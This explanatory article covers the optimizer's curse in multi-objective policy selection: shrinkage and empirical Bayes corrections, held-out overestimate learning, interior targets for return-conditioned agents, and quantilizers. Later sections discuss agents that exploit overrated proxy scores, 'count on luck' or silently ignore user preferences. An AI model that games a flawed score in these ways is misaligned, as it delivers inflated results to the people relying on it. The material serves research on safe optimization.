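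The two teams also disagree about regularization, which includes methods like the ridge penalty that restrain a model's estimates. The critics show that it can create false gains, while Bansak and colleagues suggest that it may have protected their study by making the model understate real differences between cities. Both can be right. In the toy example, the penalty made A and B look different when they weren't, and the optimizer exploited that. But if the cities really do suit different people and the penalty mostly shrinks those differences in the estimates, the predicted gain can be too low.

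## Does shrinking the estimates before choosing remove the bias?

Shrinkage removes the expected disappointment if the supervisor starts from an accurate prior, which is a probability distribution for the options' true values before anyone estimates them. With an inaccurate prior, it can leave some of the disappointment or overcorrect. The supervisor combines each estimate with the prior and then chooses by the results. Smith and Winkler proposed this remedy and called it "disciplined skepticism". Unlike lowering all the estimates by the same amount, it can change which option ranks first.

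### How far to move each estimate

Suppose option $i$ has a true value $\mu_i$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and its estimate $\hat\mu_i$ adds independent normal noise with variance $\sigma_i^2$. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of $\mu_i$ given the estimate is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_i-m)^2}{2\tau^2}-\frac{(\hat\mu_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right).$$

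This is another normal curve, so its mean lies at its peak, where the derivative of the exponent is zero:

$$\frac{m-\mu_i}{\tau^2}+\frac{\hat\mu_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}=0.$$

Solving for $\mu_i$ gives the posterior mean, the average true value in light of the estimate:

$$\tilde\mu_i=m+\lambda_i(\hat\mu_i-m),\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}.$$

The weight $\lambda_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the noise grows. If the prior has mean 5 and standard deviation 2, a policy with an estimate of 10 and a noise standard deviation of 4 gets a weight of $4/(4+16)=0.2$, so its posterior mean is 6.0. A policy with an estimate of 8 and a noise standard deviation of 1 gets a weight of 0.8 and a posterior mean of 7.4. The precise policy is the better choice, even though the noisy one has the higher estimate on the map. *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking*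 (2025) describes this adjustment for noise as a main advantage of shrinkage for ranking hospitals and similar units, since some have much noisier estimates than others.

If all the options have the same noise and the same prior, shrinking the estimates doesn't change their order. Shrinkage then matters only when the supervisor compares the winner with something outside the map, such as the warehouse's human crew.

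### Why posterior means don't disappoint on average

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) sets out the proof. Let $c$ be the option the supervisor chooses after looking at the map, by any rule at all. Once the map is fixed, so is $c$, and $\tilde\mu_c$ is by definition the average true value of that option given the map. Therefore

$$E[\mu_c-\tilde\mu_c\mid\text{map}]=E[\mu_c\mid\text{map}]-\tilde\mu_c=0.$$

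The expected disappointment is zero on every map, so it is zero on average over maps. Smith and Winkler's original theorem still holds, because it averages over the noise with the true values fixed. A supervisor instead has one fixed map and is uncertain about the true values.

Choosing the highest posterior mean also gives the best results on average. If another rule picks option $d$ from the same map, the expected true value of that option is its posterior mean $\tilde\mu_d$, which can't exceed the highest posterior mean.

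The proof still holds if the supervisor settles on preference weights $w$ only after studying the map, and then chooses policy $c$. The map determines both $w$ and $c$, so the expected weighted score is still $w$ times the policy's posterior mean vector. Setting the weights this late made the disappointment about a fifth larger when the supervisor relied on raw estimates, but it makes no difference with a correct prior.

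*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this with a simulation of drug screening. Each run has ten drugs whose true effects have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and measurement noise adds a variance of 4. In 500 runs, Senn recorded a drug picked at random, and in another 500, the drug with the highest measurement. Under the formula, a drug's true effect should average 0.2 times its measured effect. The fitted slopes were 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for those with the highest measurements.

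In this set-up, the winning measurement averages 3.44 and the winner's true effect averages 0.69, so the raw estimate is too high by 2.75 on average. Multiplying the measurement by 0.2 removes all of this bias. This weight doesn't depend on the number of drugs. A longer list increases the bias by raising the average winning measurement, but the same weight takes more off a higher measurement.

The proof has two limits. First, if the supervisor also talks to warehouse staff who know something about the policies' true values, the posterior has to include that information. Second, the proof concerns only the value of the chosen policy. A supervisor who sets that policy's posterior mean vector as a target may still choose a point slightly out of reach, because an average of several possible true values may not be attainable itself.

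### Shrinking a whole value vector

For value vectors, the weight becomes a matrix. Let $T$ be the covariance matrix of the true value vectors across policies, $S$ the covariance matrix of the noise and $m$ the prior mean vector. The posterior mean of an estimate $\hat V$ is

$$\tilde V=m+T(T+S)^{-1}(\hat V-m).$$

Suppose $m$ is zero and

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}4&-3\\-3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

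The $-3$ means that policies better on one objective tend to be worse on the other. For an estimate of (3, 3), multiplying by $(T+S)^{-1}$ gives (1.5, 1.5), and multiplying by $T$ leaves that unchanged, so it is the posterior mean. Shrinking each objective separately would use a weight of $4/5$ and give (2.4, 2.4).

Shrinking each estimate separately leaves high totals too high here because it ignores the trade-off. The sum of the two true values has a variance of only $4+4-6=2$, and the noise in the sum also has a variance of 2, so half of any unusually high total is noise. The difference between the two true values has a variance of 14, so an estimate of (3, −3) shrinks only to about (2.6, −2.6). When objectives trade off, the points that look good on every objective attract a supervisor most and deserve the most doubt.

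Shrinking changes an estimate of (3, 0) to about (2.1, −0.6). The second number falls because a policy this good on the first objective is probably below average on the second, even though the map shows it as average.

In the warehouse, policy 7 was estimated at (7.8, 18.1), but its true value was (7, 14). The twenty policies' true values have a mean of 10.5 and a variance of 33.25 on each objective, with a covariance of −33.25. The vector formula moves the estimate to (7.4, 13.6), close to the true value. Shrinking each objective separately gives (7.9, 16.5), which still overestimates the total by 3.4. This is a best case because it uses the exact covariance, which nobody could know in advance.

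Geneticists use the same formula to study how a gene variant affects many tissues at once. *Improved methods for empirical Bayes multivariate multiple testing and effect size estimation* (Yang, Carbonetto and colleagues, 2024) estimates the prior from the data as a mixture of several normal distributions, each with its own covariance matrix. Yang and colleagues warn that the estimated matrices can be quite unstable when there are many objectives and few points. The number of values to estimate per matrix grows from three for two objectives to 1,225 for the 49 tissues in their main dataset. Their new methods, which include penalties to stabilize the matrices, improved predictions on data held back from fitting.

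### Utilities that are not weighted sums

If the utility function is a weighted sum, the supervisor can apply the weights directly to the posterior mean. Otherwise, they need to calculate the utility of each true value the map allows and average the results. The proof then works as before, with utilities in place of values.

Suppose the two policies with posterior means of 6.0 and 7.4 have been rated for safety, and the supervisor requires a true score of at least 7. If the supervisor applies the threshold to the posterior means, the first policy fails and the second passes. But the true scores are still uncertain, with posterior variance $\tau^2\sigma_i^2/(\tau^2+\sigma_i^2)$. The standard deviation is 1.8 for the first policy, which has the noisier estimate, and 0.9 for the second, so their chances of meeting the threshold are 29% and 67%. A supervisor who saw only the posterior means would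 not know that the second policy has a one in three chance of failing.

### Estimating the prior from the map

Empirical Bayes methods work out the prior from the estimates themselves. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a good test case with ten labeled boxes of gold coins. One label reads 50 and is exact. Each of the other nine shows the number of coins in its box plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Those nine labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54.

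The labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of that variance, which leaves 5.0 for real differences between the boxes. The weight is therefore $5.0/71.5=0.07$, and the label of 60 shrinks to 49.4, just below the guaranteed 50. All nine boxes held 45 coins, so 50 was the right choice. The shrunken figure is still 4.4 too high, mainly because the nine labels happened to average 3.6 too high.

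In *Shrink Responsibly*, Hull and Kolesár (2026) give a general method that uses the average estimate as the prior mean and the variance of the estimates minus their average noise variance as the prior variance. They show that if the means and variances are right, the formula is the best linear predictor of the true value given the estimate, even without normality.

In the twenty-policy warehouse, where all the policies are equally good, this recipe cuts the expected disappointment from 5.9 to about 0.6. Some disappointment remains because on a little under half of the maps, the twenty estimates vary by chance more than the noise variance predicts, and the recipe treats the excess as real differences between policies. The improvement matters most for the decision about the human crew, which the supervisor wrongly replaces on about 5% of maps after shrinkage, instead of 98%.

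Hull and Kolesár also apply the method to public schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina. They use the test scores of 36,262 pupils to estimate how much each grade in each school raises scores, in standard deviations of pupils' scores.

| | Elementary schools | Middle schools |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the raw estimates (standard deviation) | 0.121 | 0.153 |
| Estimated spread of the true effects | 0.109 | 0.143 |
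| Spread of the shrunken estimates | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Average weight on the raw estimate | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Estimated reduction in mean squared error | 24% | 55% |

The middle schools benefit more, although their average weight is closer to one, because a few of them have very noisy estimates that shrinkage corrects heavily. The table also shows that shrunken estimates vary less than the true effects. A shrunken map therefore understates the range of available outcomes, and a supervisor should not use it to measure that range.

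Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can make the estimate for an exceptional option less accurate. Hull and Kolesár prove that this happens when the option's true value is more than $\sqrt{2+\sigma_i^2/\tau^2}$ standard deviations from the mean. If the noise and the true values have equal variance, the threshold is about 1.7. So if one policy is far better than the others, its shrunken estimate will usually be too low.

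Empirical Bayes treats the estimated prior as exact, while hierarchical Bayes allows for uncertainty about the prior's mean and spread by giving them probability distributions. Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical model that shrinks estimates towards a value between an overall prior mean and the average of the estimates.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, recalls independently reaching a similar solution with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in 2007. They studied a decision maker who faces one of many situations and has two options in each. If the decision maker plans to choose the option with the higher estimate in each situation, the estimated value of the whole plan is biased upward, and averaging over more situations doesn't remove the bias. Besides hierarchical Bayes, they tested the parametric bootstrap, which estimates a method's errors by simulating new data from a fitted model.

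These methods need the estimates of the rejected options as well as the selected ones. Suppose a search evaluates 1,000 policies whose true values and noise each have a standard deviation of one, and shows the supervisor only the 20 with the highest estimates. Those estimates average about 3.4 above the mean of all 1,000, while the policies' true values average about 1.7 above it. But the 20 estimates are so close together that the recipe treats their differences as noise and shrinks them all towards 3.4. The supervisor would still expect twice the real advantage over the average policy. An outcome map that lists only the estimated Pareto front has the same problem, so whoever shrinks its estimates should use the full record of the search.

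### Learning the overestimate from held-out data

Researchers can also measure the error in earlier overestimates and learn to predict it. Cattelani and Fortino (2024), in *Dual-stage optimizer for systematic overestimation adjustment applied to multi-objective genetic algorithms*, do this for whole Pareto fronts. Their method, DOSA-MO, aims to predict a patient's cancer subtype or survival accurately while using few genes. The number of genes is known exactly, but accuracy is estimated from limited patient data, and the overestimate tends to grow with the number of genes.

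DOSA-MO has three steps:

1. It splits the patients into groups, runs a search on all but one group and tests the resulting gene sets on the group left out. It repeats this for every group and records how far each estimate exceeded the test result.
2. It fits a model that predicts the overestimate from the original estimate, its standard deviation and the number of genes. Gene sets that contribute more to the front's hypervolume count for more.
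3. It runs a new search on all the patients, subtracting the predicted overestimate from every candidate's score during the search.

The adjustment happens before the final choice, so it can change which gene sets the search finds. An earlier version, *DOSA-MO* (Cattelani and Fortino, 2023), reports that this takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary search.

They tested five adjustment models in eight set-ups, with 1,081 breast cancer samples and up to 924 kidney samples. In some tests, they selected the gene sets using the breast cancer data and checked them on 2,969 samples from a separate Swedish project. Without adjustment, the best fronts overstated predictive performance by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap increased with the number of genes.

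Models based on decision trees gave the most accurate estimates, beating the unadjusted search in every set-up on the measure that compares each gene set's expected and actual performance. But they didn't significantly improve the gene sets themselves. Two other models did better at this, each beating the unadjusted search in seven of the eight set-ups. One was a support vector regression, which fits a smooth curve, and the other subtracted the weighted median overestimate from every score.

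The median's success is puzzling because subtracting a constant can't change which gene sets dominate others. Some of the gain may come from the quality score, which includes expected as well as actual performance. Random differences between searches could also contribute. Either way, the count of seven out of eight is weaker evidence of better gene sets than it appears.

Cattelani and Fortino describe a "moving target" problem. The model learns from gene sets that an unadjusted search found, but the adjusted search explores different ones, for which the model's predictions may be less accurate. The searches used for learning are also smaller than the final search. In the tests on the Swedish data, for example, each had about half the population and half the generations. Since overestimates usually grow with the number of candidates, the model may learn too small a correction.

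The equivalent for an outcome map would be to train agents on some of the data, measure their value vectors on the rest, and learn which kinds of policy fall short of their estimates. This avoids specifying a prior, but it needs enough past policies to learn from, and it misses any systematic errors that the held-out data share.

### When the prior is wrong

Ben-Haim accepts that posterior means remove the curse but asks where the probability distributions come from. The proof assumes that the supervisor's prior matches the distribution that produced the true values. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that a very wide prior leaves the estimates almost unchanged and so removes little of the bias. According to the paper, most people's priors will probably be too wide because they reflect ignorance, in which case some of the bias will remain.

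In Senn's example of ten drugs, the true effects have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how much assuming a different value changes the result. The supervisor chooses the same drug whatever value is assumed, because all the measurements are equally noisy.

| Assumed standard deviation of true effects | Weight on the estimate | Winner's average value after shrinkage | Winner's average true value | Expected disappointment |
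|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 1.00 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.72 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.69 | −0.49 |

Shrinking the estimates with a prior twice as wide as it should be still removes more than 60% of the disappointment. A prior half as wide as it should be makes the winner look worse than it is, which could lead the supervisor to reject a good option.

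With unequal noise, a wrong prior mean can also change the choice. In the example with estimates of 10 and 8, suppose the supervisor assumes a prior mean of 12 when the correct one is 5. The noisy policy then has a posterior mean of 11.6 and the precise one 8.8, so the supervisor picks the noisy policy and loses 1.4 on average. An optimistic prior favours poorly measured options because their posterior means depend on it most. The precise policy has the higher posterior mean whenever the prior mean is below about 7.3, so the supervisor only has to judge whether a typical policy is worth less than that. Finding the prior mean at which the choice changes is often easier than defending one exact prior.

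The data may not settle the question either. Senn considers a version in which the drugs belong to a chemical class and their true effects vary around an unknown class average. One drug measures 3 and the others average 1, with a noise variance of 0.5. The overall variance of a true effect is always 1, but Senn varies how much of it lies within the class. With 100 drugs, the posterior mean of the leading drug is about 1.0 if all drugs in a class have the same true effect, 2.0 if half the variance lies within the class, and 2.2 if three quarters does. These priors are the same for any single drug and differ only in how alike related drugs are. A supervisor could face the same question about policies trained by the same method.

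### Rare successes and rare blunders

A normal prior also assumes that outstanding options are very rare. *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap* (2013) simulates 1,000 quantities, of which 990 have a true value of 0 and ten have a true value of 6, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. James–Stein estimation, a classic method, shrinks every estimate by the same proportion. The average squared true value is only 0.36, so the method multiplies each estimate by about 0.26, and an estimate of 6 becomes 1.6. A supervisor with the correct prior would leave that estimate at almost exactly 6, because noise alone would hardly ever produce a value that high.

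A more flexible method replaces the normal prior with the observed distribution of the estimates. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) describes the version by the statistician Bradley Efron. For normal noise with a variance of one,

$$\tilde\mu_i=\hat\mu_i+\frac{d}{d\hat\mu_i}\log f(\hat\mu_i),$$

where $f$ is the probability density of the estimates. If the density falls as the estimates rise, the slope is negative and the formula lowers the estimate. The ten large effects form a separate peak around 6, where the slope is close to zero, so an estimate of 6 barely moves. The drawback is that finding the slope in the sparse upper tail takes a lot of estimates, far more than the twenty on the warehouse map. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) instead gives each experiment its own prior variance, which lets the prior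 have heavy tails and shrink some results less than others.

Heavy-tailed errors call for the opposite adjustment, which is to shrink extreme estimates more. Suppose the prior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the noise usually has a standard deviation of 1, but one estimate in twenty comes from a faulty simulation whose noise has a standard deviation of 20. An estimate of 25 almost certainly comes from a faulty simulation, and its posterior mean is only 5.2. An estimate of 8 is probably sound, and its posterior mean is 7.4, so the supervisor should choose the outcome estimated at 8 over the one estimated at 25.

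When two estimates have the same stated noise, the simple formula can't reverse their order, because it multiplies their distances from the mean by the same weight. With the usual noise of 1, it would turn the 25 into 21. With the true overall noise variance of about 21, it would turn the 25 into 8.2 and the 8 into 5.5, so the faulty estimate would still rank first. Even the best linear correction can therefore lead to the wrong choice, and a supervisor with a few unusually high estimates should look for faults before shrinking anything.

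### Systematic errors that survive shrinkage

If every estimate is 2 units too high, empirical Bayes leaves the whole error in place because it shrinks the estimates towards their average, which is also 2 units too high. A prior from outside the map, with a weight of 0.8 on the estimates, removes only 0.4 of the 2 units. To find the rest, the supervisor needs outcomes that don't depend on the map, such as the real results of policies already in use.

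Noise that affects all the options together can cause overcorrection. Hull and Kolesár note that the usual method requires the errors not to be too strongly correlated on average. Suppose the true values and the noise both have a variance of 4, but three quarters of the noise variance is common to all the options. The common part moves the estimates up or down together, so they vary around their average with a variance of only about 5. Subtracting the full noise variance leaves 1 for real differences instead of 4. The weight is then 0.2 instead of 0.8, and the better policies look close to average on the map.

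Systematic errors that differ between policies have the opposite effect, because the analyst mistakes them for real differences. If they make up half the error variance in the warehouse, an analyst who subtracts only the measured noise variance uses a weight of about one half. The expected disappointment is then about 2.8, compared with 0.6 when the analyst knows the full error variance. The analyst can allow for these errors by adding an estimate of their variance to the noise variance, but must get that estimate by comparing earlier predictions with real outcomes.

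## Does aiming inside the estimated front help?

Choosing a target inside the estimated front makes the supervisor more likely to get what they asked for, but usually sacrifices some real value. The supervisor asks for less than the estimated maximum, without first correcting the estimates as shrinkage would. How much this helps depends largely on what the agent would do with an unattainable target.

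### When no policy can reach the target

Suppose throughput plus safety can't exceed 10, but errors in the estimated front make a target of (6, 6) look attainable. An agent that minimizes straight-line distance to the target ends at (5, 5), one unit short on each objective. An agent that meets the throughput target first and then gets as much safety as it can ends at (6, 4), with the whole shortfall in safety.

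How the agent measures distance to the target also affects where it ends up. If squared shortfalls in safety count three times as much as those in throughput, the agent ends at (4.5, 5.5). If it adds up the two shortfalls instead, every point between (4, 6) and (6, 4) is equally close, and where it ends depends on accidents of training. Giving safety slightly more weight in that sum moves the agent to (4, 6). The distance measure therefore includes the weights that the supervisor hoped to avoid. They make no difference when the agent can hit the target exactly, so they may go unnoticed until an error in the map puts the target out of reach.

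Some agents stop behaving sensibly when their target is out of reach. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that got credit only for the part of its total reward above a threshold. On a small grid with a threshold of about 4, an unlucky first step could put the threshold out of reach. Every action then looked equally worthless, so the agent moved at random for the rest of the run.

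### Agents that take a return as an instruction

Return-conditioned agents take the desired return as an input. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) describes one trained for several objectives. After each episode, the system labels every action with the return vector that followed it and the number of steps left. A neural network learns to predict the action from the situation and those labels. After training, the supervisor enters a desired return vector, and the agent subtracts each reward it receives from that vector.

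The training method limits how ambitious the requests can be. To explore, the system takes a return vector it has already achieved and that no other dominates, and raises one objective by a random amount, up to one standard deviation of that objective across such vectors. Reymond and colleagues set this limit to keep requests achievable, because the network is reliable only slightly beyond its experience. Their agent found all ten points of the front in the submarine game, but two rival methods did not. Their reported scores measure the quality of the front, not how close each result came to its request.

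When outcomes depend on chance, asking for a high return can lower the average return. Suppose one route always earns 6, while another earns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every past episode that earned 10 took the second route, so an agent asked for 10 takes it too and earns 1 on average, when a request for 6 would have earned 6. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) notes earlier findings that such agents may "count on luck" when asked for very high returns, and attributes this to a mismatch between what counts as success and what the user wants on average.

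Ávila Pires and colleagues published the scores they requested from an agent alongside the scores it achieved. The agent tracks its reward so far and tries to bring the final total as close as possible to the requested number. They trained it on the video game Pong, in 25-second episodes, and asked for different scores. A positive score means winning more points than the opponent, with later points counting for less.

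| Requested score | Average score achieved |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −0.23 |
| −1 | −1.03 |
| −2 | −2.06 |
| −4 | −3.97 |

Six of the seven averages are within a quarter of a point of the request. When asked for 4, the agent fell short by 1.74, and Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that it had too little training data from games with such high scores. Asking for 2 reduced the shortfall to 0.10, but the agent scored 1.90 instead of 2.26, so a supervisor who just wants to win was better off with the unrealistic request.

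*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Doctor, a system that targets a single return rather than a vector. Before each action, Doctor generates candidate actions for several returns near the requested one, estimates each candidate's value, and takes the one whose estimate is closest to the request. If the best candidate's true value is within $\rho$ of the request and every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the chosen action's true value is within $\rho+2\epsilon$ of the request, because the estimates for the best candidate and the chosen one can each be off by up to $\epsilon$.

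In tests on three simulated walking robots, the check reduced the average gap between requested and achieved returns from 26.2 to 16.2, from 12.9 to 10.4 and from 28.6 to 12.0. These figures are averages over three training runs. Agents can also overshoot. In a simple maze, requests for 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2.

If the request is higher than every candidate's estimate, the closest candidate is the one with the highest estimate, so Doctor becomes a maximizer. Pei and colleagues consider this desirable, since a user who asks for a very high return presumably wants the best available. But maximizing also brings back the optimizer's curse, whereas a request in the middle of the range doesn't favour candidates whose returns are overestimated.

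Asking for "at least" some amount doesn't reliably keep an agent away from the extremes. In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) trained agents to earn exactly, more than or less than a stated return. In a game with six levers that pay 1 to 6, agents told to earn more than a given amount mostly pulled the lever that pays 6. In a pole-balancing task, agents given the same kind of command mostly earned only slightly more than the stated amount.

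Researchers can easily miss an agent that doesn't follow its instructions. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) warn in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that an agent can ignore the user's preferences completely and still score well on hypervolume. They propose a rank correlation that measures whether the return on each objective rises with the weight the user gives it. The correlation would detect an agent that ignores the user, but not one that falls short of its targets. In the Pong table, higher requests always produced higher scores, so the rank correlation would be perfect despite the large miss at 4.

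### A planner that keeps its targets attainable

Dima and colleagues avoid unattainable targets by tying each target to policies whose value vectors the planner already knows. The supervisor supplies an aspiration set, a convex region of acceptable expected totals. With $d$ objectives, the planner looks for $d+1$ reference policies whose value vectors surround a point in that region. These vectors are the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle when there are two objectives. Random mixtures of the reference policies can reach every point in the simplex, so every point in it is attainable.

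The agent then acts one step at a time, adjusting its aspiration set as it goes.

1. For each action, the planner works out the simplex of totals it can still reach by taking that action and then following the reference policies or a mixture of them.
2. It picks one candidate action freely, by any rule it likes, and one more in the direction of each corner of the current simplex.
3. It shifts a copy of the aspiration set into each candidate's simplex, shrinking the copy if it doesn't fit.
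4. It finds probabilities for the candidates that keep the average of these copies inside the current aspiration set, makes the free choice as likely as possible, and draws one candidate.
5. After the action, it observes the new situation and moves the aspiration set into that situation's simplex, allowing for the reward just received.

With one objective, each simplex is a range. Suppose the agent aims for an expected total of 6. It can reach totals from 7 to 10 after action A, and from 0 to 4 after action B. The planner freely picks A and aims for 7 after it, the closest it can get to 6. To balance this, it also uses B and aims for 4 after it. Taking A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3 gives an average of 6.

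Suppose A earns nothing immediately and leads with equal probability to a situation with a range of 4 to 8 or one with a range of 10 to 12. Because 7 was the bottom of A's range, the planner then aims for the bottom of whichever range it finds, 4 or 10, and these average 7. A single run doesn't have to end at 6, because the guarantee only covers the average over many runs.

The guarantee also assumes that the planner knows the environment's transition probabilities, and that the world is finite and never returns to an earlier situation. Because the probabilities are known, the corners of the simplex are exact, and there is no estimation noise to cause an optimizer's curse. Dima and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn the reference policies instead, and say that early experiments with a single objective were encouraging. But the corners would then be estimates, and the simplex could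 extend beyond the attainable set.

Targets inside the simplex have another advantage, which doesn't depend on noise. Far more policies can reach them than can reach targets at the edge of the attainable set, so the planner has more freedom to choose among policies by other criteria. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that make the total less variable, resemble a trusted default policy, or avoid situations from which the environment could become very unpredictable.

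### What an interior target gains under noise

The following derivation does not come from the literature. It asks what happens to the targets when the corners are noisy estimates. Suppose there are $k$ reference policies with true value vectors $V_i$ and estimates $\hat V_i=V_i+\varepsilon_i$. The supervisor names a target inside the estimated simplex, which is a mixture of the corners with probabilities $p_i$. The agent carries out the same mixture of policies, so the overestimate is

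$$\sum_i p_i\hat V_i-\sum_i p_iV_i=\sum_i p_i\varepsilon_i .$$

The error of a mixture is therefore the weighted average of its reference policies' errors.

In an idealized symmetric case, the average error at every corner points directly away from the centre and has the same size $b$. Noise can produce this pattern when each reference policy is the best-looking of many in its own direction. Let $u_i$ be the unit vector from the centre towards corner $i$, with the corners placed so that these vectors sum to zero, as in an equilateral triangle. A target a fraction $r$ of the way from the centre to corner 1 has

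$$p_1=r+\frac{1-r}{k},\qquad p_i=\frac{1-r}{k}\ \text{ for the other corners.}$$

If the supervisor fixes $r$ and the corner in advance, the expected overestimate is

$$b\sum_i p_iu_i \;=\; r\,b\,u_1+\frac{1-r}{k}\,b\sum_i u_i \;=\; r\,b\,u_1 .$$

A target halfway from the centre to a corner has half the corner's bias, and the centre has none. Random errors also partly cancel. If the errors at the $k$ corners are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$ in some direction, a target a fraction $r$ of the way from the centre to a corner has error variance $\sigma^2\big(r^2+(1-r^2)/k\big)$ in that direction. Halfway to the corner of a triangle, the standard deviation falls from $\sigma$ to $0.71\sigma$.

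The drawback is that the real advantage over the centre shrinks by the same factor $r$. For example, suppose the supervisor mixes two warehouse policies. The one that looks best has an estimated utility of 26.9 on average and a true utility of 21. The other is an old policy whose utility is known to be 15.

| Share given to the new policy | Utility on the map | True utility | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
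| 100% | 26.9 | 21.0 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 18.0 | 3.0 |
| 25% | 18.0 | 16.5 | 1.5 |
| 0% | 15.0 | 15.0 | 0 |

The supervisor gets only about half the improvement shown on the map, whatever the new policy's share. Shrinkage with a good prior would lower the estimate to about 21 while the warehouse kept the full benefit of the new policy. Mixing therefore sacrifices some of that benefit to correct an inflated number. It makes more sense if missing the target does harm of its own, for example because the manager has already promised customers a certain output.

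The comparison changes if the agent can adjust its behavior using the rewards it actually receives, as the building controller of Misra and colleagues does. In the example where the two objectives can't total more than 10, such an agent can hit a target of (4.5, 4.5) exactly, so there is no disappointment. But if it minimizes straight-line distance to the target, a target of (6, 6) takes it to (5, 5), which is better on both objectives. The interior target helps only if the agent secures throughput first. With a target of (6, 6), that agent would reach 6 on throughput and leave safety at 4, while the interior target guarantees 4.5 on safety.

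### Quantilizers

A quantilizer also accepts less than the highest estimated utility, but it does so by choosing at random among the options that look better. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the idea, which comes from the researcher Jessica Taylor. The agent starts with a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as how often a person would take it. It ranks the actions by estimated utility and draws one from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution.

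Taylor proves a limit on the expected cost of drawing from the top 10% of actions. Drawing this way makes an action at most ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The expected value of any cost that is never negative, including one that the utility estimates overlook, is therefore also at most ten times as high. For the top fraction $q$, the limit is $1/q$ times. Taylor also shows that no other strategy with the same limit on cost has a higher expected utility according to the estimates.

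If all the options are equally good and their errors are normal, the top fraction $q$ of estimates are too high by an average of $\varphi(z)/q$ standard deviations, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $z$ is the cut-off. For the top 10%, $z$ is 1.28 and the average overestimate is about 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 3.24 for the option with the highest estimate out of 1,000. The next table also gives the true gain over a random choice when the options' true values are normal and vary as much as the errors.

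| Choice among 1,000 options | Overestimate if all are equally good | True gain if they differ | Limit on expected cost, as a multiple of a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1,000 |
| Random draw from the top 1% | 2.65 | 1.87 | 100 |
| Random draw from the top 10% | 1.75 | 1.24 | 10 |
| Random draw from the top half | 0.80 | 0.56 | 2 |

When the options differ, the overestimate is as large as the true gain in every row, so a quantilizer reduces both by the same proportion, much as mixing does. Its main advantage is protection against rare disasters. If one of the 1,000 options is disastrous but has the highest estimate, a maximizer always picks it, while a quantilizer that draws at random from the top 10% picks it 1% of the time.

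That protection depends on the base distribution. If the disastrous option has a base probability of 10% or more and the highest estimate, the same quantilizer always picks it. The limit on expected harm still holds but no longer helps. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a related example exactly, with a handful of possible outputs. When the score overrates rare, poor outputs, light optimization raises the average true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, but heavier optimization lowers it to 0.40. When the score instead overrates a common output, optimization makes the results worse from the start.

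*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more hopeful result for agents that stay close to a baseline. However tightly we restrict the information a substitute reward can carry about the true one, some substitute lets a sufficiently limited optimizer beat the baseline. This guarantees only that a suitable substitute exists. A particular score may not be one, as the overrated common output shows.

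MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One possible reason is that the limit on expected harm loosens with each draw. An agent that draws from the top 10% separately at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. In a discussion of risk-averse AI, a writer for the research group Forethought also said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

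### How large should the margin be?

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the two extremes between which any margin has to lie. A decision maker can stay safe by ignoring the predictions and doing nothing, or trust them fully and often get poor results.

Suppose the warehouse supervisor takes the highest estimated total of throughput and safety, subtracts a margin, and asks for what is left. No policy can deliver more than 21. If the margin is 5.9, the average overestimate, the target is unattainable on about 47% of maps, because the highest error varies from map to map. The margin has to be about 8.9 for the target to be attainable on 95% of maps. The supervisor then asks for 18 on average, 3 units less than the warehouse could deliver. With a hundred equally good policies instead of twenty, the margin would have to be about 10.4 to reach the same 95%.

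The right margin also depends on what the supervisor wants. If the supervisor cares only about throughput, the average overestimate is 0.2, so most of a margin of 5.9 would be wasted.

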